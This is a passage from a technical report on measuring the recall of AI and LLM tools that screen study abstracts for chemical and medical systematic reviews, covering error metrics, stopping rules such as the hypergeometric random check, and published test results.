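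That formula assumes the same record could be drawn twice. An exact calculation for drawing without replacement, using the hypergeometric distribution, gives slightly better limits. The table also shows how quickly the limits worsen if the sample contains a relevant study.

| Relevant records among the 300 checked | Best estimate of recall | Most studies that may be missing | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
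| 0 | 100% | 38 | 84% |
| 1 | 94% | 60 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 81 | 71% |

To show a recall of at least 95% here, people would have to rule out having missed more than ten relevant studies. That would take a sample of about 950 records, nearly a quarter of the pile, with no relevant studies in it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a better sampling scheme could reduce this number only so far without assumptions about where the missed records are. By their formula, any scheme that passes a pile with no relevant studies 95% of the time would still require reading at least 327 records on average.

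The same calculation gives a less reassuring result for SciLitBench. Zabaleta and Lin found two relevant papers in a sample of 500 discarded records, which suggested recall of about 92%. At 95% confidence, however, the 36,816 discarded records could have contained up to about 460 relevant papers, and recall could have been as low as 79%.

These limits assume that the people checking the sample recognise every relevant record. In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, a single screener found only about 87% of relevant studies. At that rate, the 40 studies that might be missing in the first calculation become 46, and the lowest recall falls from 83% to 81%. Two independent readers would be safer. They also need to judge the sample by the same standard as the studies found earlier. If those 200 studies all passed full-text screening, the readers should check the full paper for any promising abstract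 in the sample.

Sometimes nobody has read all the kept records either, for example when a team tests a tool before the main screening begins. The team then needs a random sample from each pile. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a tool keeps 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. People check 300 discarded sentences and find none relevant, then check 500 kept ones and find 100 relevant. With 97.5% confidence for each limit, the discard pile contains at most 853 relevant sentences and the kept pile at least 4,983. Recall is therefore at least 85%, and the stricter 97.5% limits are needed to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

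Testing several tools or cut-offs raises the number of records needed, because one of them may pass by luck. With ten candidates, showing that the false omission rate is at most 1% takes a sample of 528 records with no relevant studies for each candidate, instead of 299. Using the same sample to decide when to stop screening and to estimate recall biases the estimate, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021).

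Madeyski and colleagues advise against intervals based on the binomial distribution, which underlies the simple formulas above, because it assumes that abstracts are independent and drawn from the same distribution. They recommend drawing many smaller subsamples from the labelled sample, without replacement, and seeing how much the results vary. Their objection is a good one when someone uses results from one chemical to predict performance on the next. It matters much less for a random sample from a fixed set of records, because the uncertainty then comes from which records the sample happens to include, and the exact calculation does not require the abstracts to be independent. Subsampling fails when the labelled sample contains no misses, because every subsample then shows perfect recall.

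### Composite scores

Many published tests report a single composite score, most often F1, which equals 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN). It ignores the irrelevant records that the tool correctly discarded, and it counts a missed study as no worse than an unnecessary abstract. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

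The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A tool that discards every record can still have high accuracy, but its MCC is undefined. However, MCC treats false positives and false negatives symmetrically. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted MCC, which multiplies the numbers of true positives and false negatives by a weight, 10 by default, before applying the formula. With the default weight, this is equivalent to calculating the ordinary MCC for a collection with ten times as many relevant records.

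The next table compares the tool from the 1,000-record example with a stricter tool that misses four times as many studies.

| | Original tool | Stricter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records kept | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Irrelevant records kept | 82 | 3 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| MCC | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Weighted MCC | 0.74 | 0.73 |

F1 and MCC are both much higher for the stricter tool, which misses 40% of the relevant studies. The weighted MCC is almost equal for the two tools. Near-equal scores are still wrong for a safety decision, because the stricter tool saves people from reading 79 abstracts but loses six relevant studies.

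The weighted score did much better on the 9,695-paper SESR-Eval review mentioned above. Madeyski and colleagues found that a different model scored best on each of accuracy, MCC and weighted MCC. The false omission rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Relevant papers missed, of 515 | Irrelevant papers kept | False omission rate | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
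| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (best accuracy) | 326 (63%) | 213 | 3.5% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (best MCC) | 226 (44%) | 331 | 2.5% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (best weighted MCC) | 30 (6%) | 1,743 | 0.4% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (2%) | 7,598 | 0.6% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o looks like a sensible choice here. GPT-4.1 nano missed 20 fewer papers, but it kept most of the collection and would have saved little work. The false omission rate is misleading even for comparing these two models. GPT-4.1 nano has the higher rate because it discarded so few records, even though it missed a third as many papers.

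MCC and weighted MCC ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 SESR-Eval reviews that Madeyski and colleagues could compare. In all 12, the model ranked first by weighted MCC had the higher recall. A weight of about 2.7 or less was enough to change the top model in half of these reviews, and none needed a weight above 6.4. This is good evidence that ordinary MCC undervalues missed studies, but it does not show that 10 is the right weight. Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent rationale for 10, and one of the papers they examined used 30.

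A higher weighted score does not always mean fewer missed studies. In one of the two reviews screened by ChatGPT-4, a stricter cut-off missed 16 papers and a looser one missed 14. The stricter cut-off still had the higher weighted MCC (0.33 versus 0.20) because it kept 18 fewer irrelevant papers. Madeyski and colleagues present this as a reasonable trade-off. It may be for a survey of software research, but a toxicologist would want to know what the two additional missed papers were before accepting it.

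More seriously, any fixed weight treats all missed studies as equally important, a limitation that Madeyski and colleagues raise. Only some missed studies would change an exposure limit. A composite score can help a team choose which of several models to test further, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to let a tool discard chemical studies unread.

### Reporting lost evidence and all four counts

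Madeyski and colleagues' more useful advice is to report the miss rate, which they call "lost evidence", for every test, along with all four counts for each model, prompt and review. Only seven of the 29 papers they examined gave the four counts, though another four gave enough information to reconstruct them. Five papers claimed to measure savings in work, but none of those accounted for the consequences of missed studies in the calculation.

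Their case for publishing the four counts is strong, because anyone who has them can calculate every measure in this section, apply a different weight or combine the results with those of other tests. Percentages alone don't allow this, as EPA's 5% shows. The counts also reveal unusual test sets. Two of the 24 reviews in SESR-Eval contained no excluded papers, so any model that kept at least one paper had a precision of 100% on those two.

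Madeyski and colleagues also recommend counting a record as kept when the tool returns no usable answer, because a person would then have to read it. The biomedical benchmark that prompted their work excluded such records. When there are few relevant records, this choice can change recall noticeably. Suppose a tool keeps 16 of 20 relevant records, discards two and fails to answer on the other two. Excluding the failures gives a recall of 16 ÷ 18, or 89%. Counting them as kept gives 18 ÷ 20, or 90%, provided that people read them. If the software discards them by default, recall is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%.

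Madeyski and colleagues also require a team that plans to use a tool on a live review to set the largest acceptable miss rate before testing it. If the tool misses more than that, the team should revise it or return the work to people. They leave the choice of rate to the review's stakeholders.

In a live review, however, people know only TP and FP, because they read what the tool keeps. They can only estimate FN and TN from a sample of the discard pile. For the pile of 4,000, an accurate FN entry would state, rather than just zero, that people checked 300 of the discarded records and found none relevant, and that up to 38 relevant studies may remain at 95% confidence.

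## Deciding when screening can stop

A ranking tool saves work only if people leave the bottom of the list unread. Recall then depends on how many relevant records are in the unread part, which nobody knows when screening stops. Most published tests avoid this problem by replaying finished reviews, in which every record is already labeled. The tester can see when the 95th of 100 relevant records appears, and counts the records after it as work saved. A team screening the literature on a new chemical has labels only for the records it has read, so it needs a stopping rule.

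Suppose a team has screened the top of a ranked list and found 95 relevant records, and 1,000 records are still unread. If five of the unread records are relevant, recall is 95 ÷ 100, or 95%. If six are, it is 95 ÷ 101, or about 94%. If the team wants at least 95% recall, it therefore has to rule out there being six or more relevant records among the unread ones.

### Runs, fixed shares and the bend in the curve

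A popular rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant records, often 50 or 100. In the example, a run of 50 would be weak evidence that no relevant records remain. If six remained and the next 50 came up in random order, all 50 would be irrelevant about 73% of the time. A run is more informative when the ranking is good, because relevant records should come up sooner. But the team doesn't know how well the program ranks the kinds of study that haven't been found yet.

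Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this rule on 21 finished reviews, most of them about drugs, and simulated the screening of each 100 times. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but missed the 95% recall target in 39% of cases. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, add that the fifth percentile of recall was as low as 53%, and call that risk unacceptable in any review.

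Waiting for a longer run of irrelevant records doesn't solve the problem, because the right length varies widely between reviews. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulated screenings with ASReview on five finished reviews and measured the longest stretch of irrelevant records between two relevant ones. It averaged 2% of the list in one review and 31% in another. In a third, with 975 records, it reached 61% in the worst simulation, or almost 600 records. Their standard is strict, since a rule fails if it misses a single study. But long gaps are a real danger in chemical reviews, because a program that has learned from animal studies could run out of animal studies to show and then present hundreds of irrelevant records before the first survey of factory workers.

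Kempny and colleagues also describe a live review in which this happened. The team stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, leaving about 32,500 of 35,353 records unread. They later found relevant records among the unread ones by checking reference lists.

Another simple rule is to stop after reading a fixed share of the list. Pijls (2023), in *Machine Learning assisted systematic reviewing in orthopaedics*, tested ASReview on three reviews and found between 58% and 79% of the relevant papers in the first 10% of the list. Finding all of them required reading about 30% of the list in the easiest review and 65% in the hardest. In the hardest review, many abstracts omitted the type of hip implant, and some records had only a title. Old toxicology reports have the same defects. Across the five reviews in Kempny and colleagues' simulations, the average position of the last relevant study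 ranged from 2.9% to 76.9% of the way through the list, so no single percentage would have been both safe and useful.

Some teams plot the number of relevant records found against the number read, and stop at the "knee", where the curve bends and flattens. A flat curve means that relevant records have become rare, but a long unread list can still contain many. If the last 300 records in the example had included five relevant ones, the curve would look nearly flat. At that rate, the 1,000 unread records would contain about 17 more, and recall would be 85%. The flat part can also be very long. *Methods and Systems to Estimate Recall While Screening an Ordered List* (Howard, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the patent on SWIFT-Active Screener's recall estimate, includes a search on PFOS and PFOA, two PFAS chemicals. Sorting the records by keyword put 97% of the relevant ones in the first 15% of the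 list, but the last relevant record appeared only after 95% of the list.

A team can also screen a random sample at the start, use it to estimate the total number of relevant records, and stop after finding that number or a set share of it. The estimate is usually too imprecise for this. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated the outcomes for a random sample of 1,000 from 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant. In 48% of cases, the estimate would be low enough for the team to stop before reaching 95% recall. In 29%, it would be so high that the team would screen every record without reaching the stopping point. The rule would save work and meet the recall target in only 23%. Kempny and colleagues report that the rule worked in 2% of their simulations, but this overstates the risk of missing studies because they count as failures the roughly 40% of cases in which the estimate was too high and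 the team would have missed nothing. The rule missed at least one study in the other 58%, and in one simulation it missed 84.

### SWIFT-Active Screener's recall estimate

When Howard and colleagues released SWIFT-Review in 2016, they said the lack of any signal for when to stop was a barrier to its use. *SWIFT-Active Screener* (Howard, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program that displays an estimate of recall while people screen. The program goes back a fixed number of relevant records and counts the irrelevant ones people have read since. From that count, it estimates what proportion of the unread records are relevant, using the negative binomial distribution, which describes how many failures come before a given number of successes.

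In a simplified version, if the last 500 records read in the example included two relevant ones, the rate is 0.4%, and the 1,000 unread records should contain about four more. Estimated recall is 95 ÷ 99, or 96%, and the team can stop. If the last 200 records had included two relevant ones, the rate would be 1%, estimated recall would be 90%, and the team would continue screening.

The estimate can be too high by chance. If the true rate were 1%, a random stretch of 500 records would contain two or fewer relevant ones about 12% of the time. The program would then display a recall of 96% when the true recall was about 90%.

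Howard and colleagues tested the program on 26 finished reviews. On average, people would have found 95% of the relevant articles after screening 40% of the list, or 34% in the five reviews with at least 5,000 references. These percentages measure how good the ranking is, not when a team following the displayed estimate would have stopped. That would be later if, as the paper reports, the estimate is conservative. That finding comes from the same 26 reviews, and the estimate might not be conservative in a new one.

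Callaghan and Müller-Hansen object that the program gives a single number with no margin of error, and that the 2020 paper includes neither the code nor the exact equation. The user also has to choose how many relevant records the program looks back over. Callaghan and colleagues note that the estimate's reliability depends on this setting, and that the best value depends on results the user doesn't have yet. The user therefore can't convert a displayed recall of 95% into a probability that true recall is at least 95%. The patent describes a "statistically derived bound" on recall, which would be a figure that true recall is unlikely to fall below, but its procedure displays an estimate and leaves the screener to decide whether enough references have been found.

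### A random check with a stated error rate

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a rule that does come with a probability. The team stops following the ranking at some point and reads unread records in random order instead. It then asks how likely it would be to find so few relevant ones if recall were still below the target. The smallest number of relevant records that would put recall below the target is

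K = (r + k) ÷ target − r + 1, rounded down

where *r* is the number of relevant records found before the random check and *k* is the number found during it. With 95 found, none in the check and a target of 95%, K = 100 − 95 + 1 = 6, as before. The hypergeometric distribution then gives the probability *p* of finding *k* or fewer relevant records in *n* random draws if K of the unread records were relevant. The team can stop when *p* falls below 5%.

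If the check finds nothing, the calculation is short. After 393 draws from the 1,000 unread records, 607 remain, and the probability that all six relevant records are among those 607 is

p = (607 × 606 × 605 × 604 × 603 × 602) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995) = 4.95%

If recall were below 95%, the chance of finding no relevant records in 392 random draws could still be just over 5%. The team therefore has to read about 390 of the 1,000 records and find none relevant before it can claim 95% recall with 95% confidence. If it finds one relevant record, it has to read 520 in total.

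Passing at the first attempt requires recall well above the target. If recall were exactly 95%, with five relevant records remaining, a check of 393 records would find at least one of them 92% of the time, and the team would have to continue screening. Even at 99% recall, with one relevant record left, this would happen 39% of the time.

The number of unread records the team must check depends heavily on how many relevant records it has already found. The table assumes 1,000 unread records, a target of 95%, and a check that finds no relevant records.

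| Relevant records found so far | Number left that would break the target | Unread records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | 26 | 108 |
| 95 | 6 | 393 |
| 19 | 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 1 | 951 |

With five relevant records found, a single missed study puts recall below 95%, and reviewers would have to read almost everything to be confident that none was missed. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen saw the same effect in a software-engineering review with 47 relevant papers among 5,999. Ranked screening had found 45 of them with 5,029 records still unread, but ruling out three more would take a random sample of nearly 3,200 records with no relevant ones in it. In a larger set on proton-beam therapy, with 240 relevant papers, the equivalent sample would be about 700 records. In the main example, lowering the target to 90% would reduce the sample needed from 393 records to 238.

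Their simulations compare the rules at a 95% target:

| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Random check | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same test applied to the ranked list | 1.0% | 17% |

The reliable rules save less than half as much reading as the run of 50. Part of the gap comes from using a basic ranking model, and a better one would save more. But the random check is valuable to a regulator because its error rate doesn't depend on the ranking. If the ranking is poor, people read more records and recall doesn't suffer, whereas with a run of 50 they miss studies.

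The version in the last row skips the random check and treats the most recently screened records as a random sample. It did best in the simulations, but it assumes that records near the top of the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as those further down. That assumption could fail in a chemical review if the program ranked an unfamiliar kind of study at the bottom, and none of the 21 reviews was in toxicology, so the random check is safer for a binding decision. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for repeated testing as records come in, but the rate of stopping too early stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 5% in a million simulated checks for each of six scenarios.

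### SAFE and more recent work

*The SAFE procedure* (Boetje and van de Schoot, 2024) combines several rules of thumb so that one can catch what another misses. People first screen a random set, for example 1% of the records, to estimate how many are relevant. They then follow the ranking until they have met four conditions: found every known key paper, read at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones, read at least 10% of all records, and seen no relevant record in the last 50 or so. Next, a different kind of model re-ranks the unread records, and people read on until they reach another run of about 50 irrelevant ones. Finally, an independent screener rechecks the discarded records that seem most likely to be relevant.

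For a search of 10,000 records, the first step might find two relevant records in 100, which suggests 200 overall. The team would then have to read at least 1,000 records, because the 10% minimum is higher than twice the estimate, which is 400. The second model is probably the most useful part for toxicology, since it may find studies that the first model ranked low because of their vocabulary. The key papers are a weaker safeguard, because screening can find well-known papers and still miss an obscure laboratory report. The procedure also assumes that few records lack an abstract.

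SAFE does not set a target recall or a confidence level. Boetje and van de Schoot developed it with feedback from 26 specialists and users and warn that its numbers are only examples. Teams tend to adapt it. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026), a test on dementia care, used only the minimum share of records screened, the run of irrelevant records and the use of prior knowledge. A team that stops after 50 irrelevant records in a row but skips the second model loses much of SAFE's protection against missing relevant studies.

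Another approach is to stop when further studies would no longer change the result. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) tracks how much the pooled estimate changes as studies are added, and recommends stopping only when this and every other criterion that matters to the review are satisfied. This makes sense when the result is an average over many studies. But an exposure limit often depends on the one study that found harm at the lowest dose, and the average can look stable until that study is found.

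*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025) found no consensus on a stopping rule and noted that most ready-made tools don't include one. In 2024, Callaghan and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements: the user sets the target recall, the rule gives a confidence level that holds up in tests, and no setting depends on what the screening will find. Of the rules described here, only the hypergeometric test comes close to meeting all three. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,271 reviews from three leading sources and found that some teams left out important details, including their stopping rules. About 12% of the reviews used a tool with machine-learning features, and roughly 90% of those did not make clear whether the team had used the features.

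### What "95%" refers to

Even a team that reports its threshold may describe it wrongly. *Evidence on the ecological and physical effects of built structures* (2024), a survey of research on coral reefs, correctly defines SWIFT-Active Screener's figure as a running estimate of the percentage of relevant articles that people have already screened. In toxicology, Whaley, Blain and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying assessment criteria for in vitro studies*, used the same program but misdescribed its threshold as "95% confidence that an automated decision to exclude would be correct".

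These are very different claims. With 95 relevant records found and 1,000 unread, an estimated recall of 95% means that about five relevant records remain, so 99.5% of the exclusions are correct. If only 95% of the exclusions were correct, 50 relevant records would remain and recall would be 66%. Requiring 95% of exclusions to be correct is also a weak standard when relevant records are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a program that excluded every record would pass. The word "confidence" is also wrong, because the program's estimate has no confidence level.

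The mistake seems to be in the description, so the screening itself may have been fine. Inexperience with the program doesn't fully explain the mistake, because two of the paper's eight authors, Andrew Rooney and Vickie Walker, also helped write the 2020 paper that introduced it. A regulator who took the sentence literally would not know what recall the team was aiming for.

*Usability and agreement of the SWIFT-ActiveScreener systematic review support tool* (2024) confuses sensitivity with agreement. It says that the program should reach 95% sensitivity, then reports that it did better than expected because its predictions agreed with the human screeners 97.9% of the time. Agreement, like accuracy, can be very high even when sensitivity is poor.

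### How EPA applies its threshold

EPA's rule to screen 95% of the references that the software predicts to be relevant is also ambiguous. It most likely means screening until estimated recall reaches 95%, but read literally, it could mean screening 95% of the references that the software classes as relevant. A relevant study that the software wrongly classed as irrelevant would then not count toward the 95%.

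The TBBPA protocol does little to clear this up. EPA reports using SWIFT-Active Screener for title and abstract screening in all five main disciplines, but the screening chapter gives no recall threshold and refers readers to the 2021 draft for details of the program. For the 2025 update, EPA reports that 570 hazard records went through this step and 125 went on to full-text screening, but not how many of the 570 a person had read when screening stopped. Hou and colleagues explained in an earlier poster that the program lets EPA staff screen only a portion of the references by hand.

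If the estimate was accurate and the 125 records were 95% of those that should have gone forward, six or seven were missed. About half of the 125 passed full-text screening, so the loss would be three or four usable studies. EPA could check the estimate with a modest amount of extra screening. For example, if its screeners had read 300 of the 570 records, they could check a random sample of 93 from the remaining 270. If none were relevant, the hypergeometric test would show at least 95% recall with 95% confidence.

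For 1,1,2-trichloroethane, the same test would save almost no reading. Only five of 369 hazard records went forward, so the team would have to read more than 95% of the remaining records. Reading every record is simpler for an update of that size.

The threshold also doesn't account for human error. Shirke and colleagues justify their 95% threshold in the PFAS project as comparable to human error rates, but screeners' errors add to the records missed by stopping early. If screening reaches 95% of the relevant records in the ranked list and a pair of screeners recognises 97.5% of those, as in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, overall recall is about 93%. The recall estimate misses the second loss because it is calculated as if every rejected record were irrelevant. The PFAS team took a sensible precaution against the first loss by searching the unread records again with a second classifier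 after reaching the threshold.

### When no stopping rule is needed

A team can use the ranking only to set the reading order and still read every record. This saves less work than stopping early, but full-text screening can begin sooner on the best candidates. The team can also switch from two screeners to one for the bottom of the list, an option that Callaghan and colleagues mention. In the main example, two people checking 393 random records would read 786 abstracts in total. One person could read all 1,000 records with about a quarter more effort and, at the recall that Gartlehner and colleagues measured for single screeners, would find about five in six of the relevant ones. Reading them all is often a better use of time than a random check that mainly produces a confidence statement, although a regulator may want the statement too.

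Stopping rules are also irrelevant when an LLM screener returns a decision on every record. The misses are then among the records the model discarded, which people can sample as they would after a keyword filter. People need a stopping rule again if the model gives scores instead, such as the 1-to-7 ratings in Hida and colleagues' test, and they read down from the highest score until they decide they have seen enough. The random check then works as it does for any other ranked list.

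## Test results in medicine

Researchers have tested screening tools on medical reviews far more often than on chemical ones, and have reported recall from 14% to 100%. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026) found 222 evaluations published since January 2021 of AI tools for evidence reviews, and 137 of them covered title and abstract screening. Few of the 222 took place in a working review.

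### Abstrackr and DistillerAI

Before LLMs, a screening tool had to learn each review's topic from the team's decisions, and there were often too few. Gates, Johnson and Hartling (2018), in *Technology-assisted title and abstract screening for systematic reviews*, tested Abstrackr three times on each of four projects at a Canadian review centre. They screened records until the program offered predictions, which took between 210 and 607 records on average, then compared the predictions with the human reviewers' decisions. Average recall ranged from 79% to 96%. In the project with 96% recall, Abstrackr kept 90% of the records, so it saved almost no reading.

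In the largest project, a diabetes review with 47,385 records, Abstrackr would have spared people 88% of the reading but missed 16, 20 or 25 of the 205 studies in the final review, depending on the run. In a review of antipsychotic drugs, one run missed one study and another missed 14. Gates and colleagues report the diabetes loss as a "proportion missed" of 0.1%. This is a false omission rate, and it makes the loss seem much smaller than the share of included studies missed, which was up to 12%.

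DistillerAI did worse in a study by Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*. Five teams of professional reviewers received the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression, and each team trained the tool on 300 of them. On its own, the tool then found an average of 14% of the remaining relevant trials, and for one team it found none. A single human screener found 78%. When a second person settled disagreements between the screener and the tool, recall was still 78%, because that person usually sided with the screener.

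The researchers had chosen the cut-off score of 0.5 in advance, expecting it to give high recall, but at that score the tool missed almost all the trials. With a slightly lower cut-off of 0.45, the tool would have found nearly all of them but left 65% of the abstracts to read.

### What a better prompt can do

An LLM needs no training records from the review, but its recall depends heavily on the prompt. In *Prompting is all you need*, Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024) tried a series of prompts on the same 400 abstracts with a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

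| Prompt | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only, with a one-word answer | 30% | 100% |
| The same, plus ten labelled examples | 56% | 100% |
| Criteria, with reasoning before the answer | 74.5% | 98% |
| Reasoning through the listed criteria | 86.5% | 96% |
| The same, plus the review's aims and a warning about abstracts | 94.5% | 94% |

From the third prompt on, the instructions also told the model to keep any record it was unsure about. When the model reasoned freely, it sometimes skipped the exclusion criteria, so the fourth prompt told it to base its reasoning on the list of criteria. The model also misidentified the review's purpose, so the last prompt stated it and added that abstracts leave things out and that including relevant papers is important.

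Cao and colleagues tuned the prompt on one review, then tested it on new records from that review and on nine other reviews, without changing the reviews' own criteria. This design is stronger than most because it tests whether the wording works on new topics. Vector Institute's *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews in Medicine* (2025), a summary from a co-author's employer, reports the final publication's results. Across the ten reviews, the prompt had a recall of 97.7% and a specificity of 85.2%, compared with 49.0% and 97.9% for a plain prompt. Screening one review's abstracts with the prompt cost between $17 and $157, while having one person screen them would have cost between $195 and $1,667.

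If 100 of 5,000 records were relevant, a tool with that recall and specificity would miss two or three relevant studies and leave people about 820 records to read.

The same prompt worked less well with some newer models. On the 400 tuning abstracts, recall fell from 94.5% to 83.5% with GPT-4 Turbo and to 79.5% with GPT-4o. A team that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume recall will stay the same or improve.

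### otto-SR

Christian Cao, the first author of that study, later developed otto-SR, a system that automates several stages of a review. It screens with GPT-4.1, according to UBC Wiki. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao's team tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the reference standard. otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level researchers working in pairs had a similar specificity, 98.1%, but a recall of only 81.7%. At a conference in May 2026, Cao presented the paper as evidence of "superhuman performance".

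The team also had otto-SR redo 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records, in two days. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the usual way of calculating quartiles, this means it missed no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three. The original reviews had included 64 studies in total, about five each, so one missed study could be a fifth of a review's evidence. The median doesn't show the largest number of studies missed in any one review. The original teams may well have missed more studies than otto-SR did, given how many extra eligible studies it found.

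### Five models on 23 Cochrane reviews

Sanghera and colleagues used every review in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane database, which prevented them from picking easy topics. The table shows how five models and three combinations of them performed on 119,695 records, of which 271 were relevant. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model or combination | Recall | Relevant records missed | Share of all records kept |
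|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 26 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.1% | 43 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 82.3% | 48 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.6% | 66 | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o or Claude says keep | 93.7% | 17 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o or Llama says keep | 95.2% | 13 | 24% |
| Gemini and Claude both say keep | 69.0% | 84 | 1.1% |

Adding Claude to GPT-4o was worthwhile because it found nine relevant records that GPT-4o had missed, with very little extra reading. Adding Llama found 13 but more than quadrupled the number of records to read. Requiring two models to agree saved the most work but missed almost a third of the relevant records.

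Sanghera and colleagues emphasise the combinations of models with perfect recall. On the full set of records there were four, and each included GPT-3.5, which had found every relevant record by itself. Adding a second model could therefore only increase the number of records left to read. The best of the four combinations saved 41.8% of the screening work.

GPT-3.5 might not repeat its perfect score on a new review. The researchers developed their first prompts on that model and chose its final prompt because it found every relevant record in the development set. Those relevant records were apparently the same ones as in the full test.

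### Small models and newer ones

Cheap language models can screen medical literature well. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three completed reviews with a total of 30,566 records. Each model rated each record from 0 to 100, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. With a cut-off of 75, set in advance, the vote kept all 80 studies included in the final reviews and discarded between 86% and 96% of the irrelevant records. If those 80 were a random sample of relevant studies, the result would show a recall of at least 96% with 95% confidence, but three topics are limited evidence of how the models would perform on another.

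GPT-4o mini cost at most $1.93 per review. The other two models ran for free on the team's own computer and took up to about four hours. Running models locally would suit an agency with confidential company reports. The team kept records without abstracts in the test. It scored unusable answers as 0, which discarded those records. This was its one risky choice, but it affected at most 0.3% of answers.

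Martin, Witkowski and colleagues had less success with gpt-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, in *Accuracy of Cloud-Based Large Language Models to Screen Abstracts*, a conference abstract from November 2026. The model rated every abstract in five commercial reviews five times, on a scale from 1 (definitely exclude) to 5 (definitely include). Even when the team discarded a record only if all five ratings were 1, recall was 90% for a review of the burden of rare infections and 98% for a review of cancer treatments.

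For two reviews of treatment effectiveness, Martin and colleagues found a cut-off that reduced human screening by 40% to 43% while keeping recall at 95% or more. They found no safe cut-off for a burden-of-illness review or for a broad review supporting the value of genetic tests. They attribute this partly to facts that journal abstracts leave out.

Tests of larger recent models often use few records. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, ran GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 165 abstracts from one review about joint infections. Fagerberg and colleagues used one Cochrane review with 790 records. *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* extends this kind of test to several medical fields. Companies have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what the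 best current models can do.

### Why the results differ so much

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the peer-reviewed tests available by January 2025. In the nine that covered screening, the models wrongly excluded between 1% and 83% of relevant studies, with a median of 28%. Most of these tests used versions of ChatGPT or GPT-4 that are now obsolete. In most of the tests reviewed, the researchers already knew the right answers or had adjusted their prompts to improve the results. That should have made the models look better, so the median of 28% is, if anything, too low.

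Differences in prompts account for part of the range in results. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts with three open models, on four reviews published after the models' training ended. Average recall was 83.6%, and average specificity was only 36.6%. Adding the review's criteria to the prompt improved the F1 score by eight points but lowered recall by almost five, because without the criteria the models kept more papers, both relevant and irrelevant. The prompts with the best F1 scores would save up to $18,552 per review, by the study's estimate, but they found only 72.2% of the relevant papers.

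The score also depends on the reference standard. In the test of compact models, the majority vote at a cut-off of 50 kept more than 90% of the records that people had kept after reading the abstract, and 100% of those that passed full-text screening. Studies that report only the abstract-level figure will look worse than studies that report only the full-text figure.

Prevalence mainly affects precision. *LitAutoScreener*, a 2025 test of a screening tool built on three different LLMs, reports a recall of 98% to 100% and a precision of about 97% to 98%, far above anything in the Cochrane test. Its error counts imply that about 345 of roughly 1,130 records, or 31%, were relevant. With GPT-4o, the tool wrongly kept seven of the roughly 785 irrelevant records. At a prevalence of 2%, the same error rate would give a precision of about 70%. That would still be very good, but a team planning its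 workload from the published figure would underestimate how many irrelevant records it had to review.

Choosing a cut-off after seeing the answers also makes a tool look better than it would in practice. Sciurti and colleagues calculated the best cut-off for each model in each review, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 55 in one review, 65 in another and 97 in the third. A team that tuned the cut-off on the third review and used it on the first would discard many records it should have kept. At the three preset cut-offs, the model kept nearly every record in the third review, with a specificity of about 13%.

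Performance also depends on the topic, and people and models seem to struggle with some of the same reviews. Sanghera and colleagues found that variation in the models' recall across reviews explained about 20% of the variation in people's recall. They suggest unclear criteria and poor reporting as possible causes.

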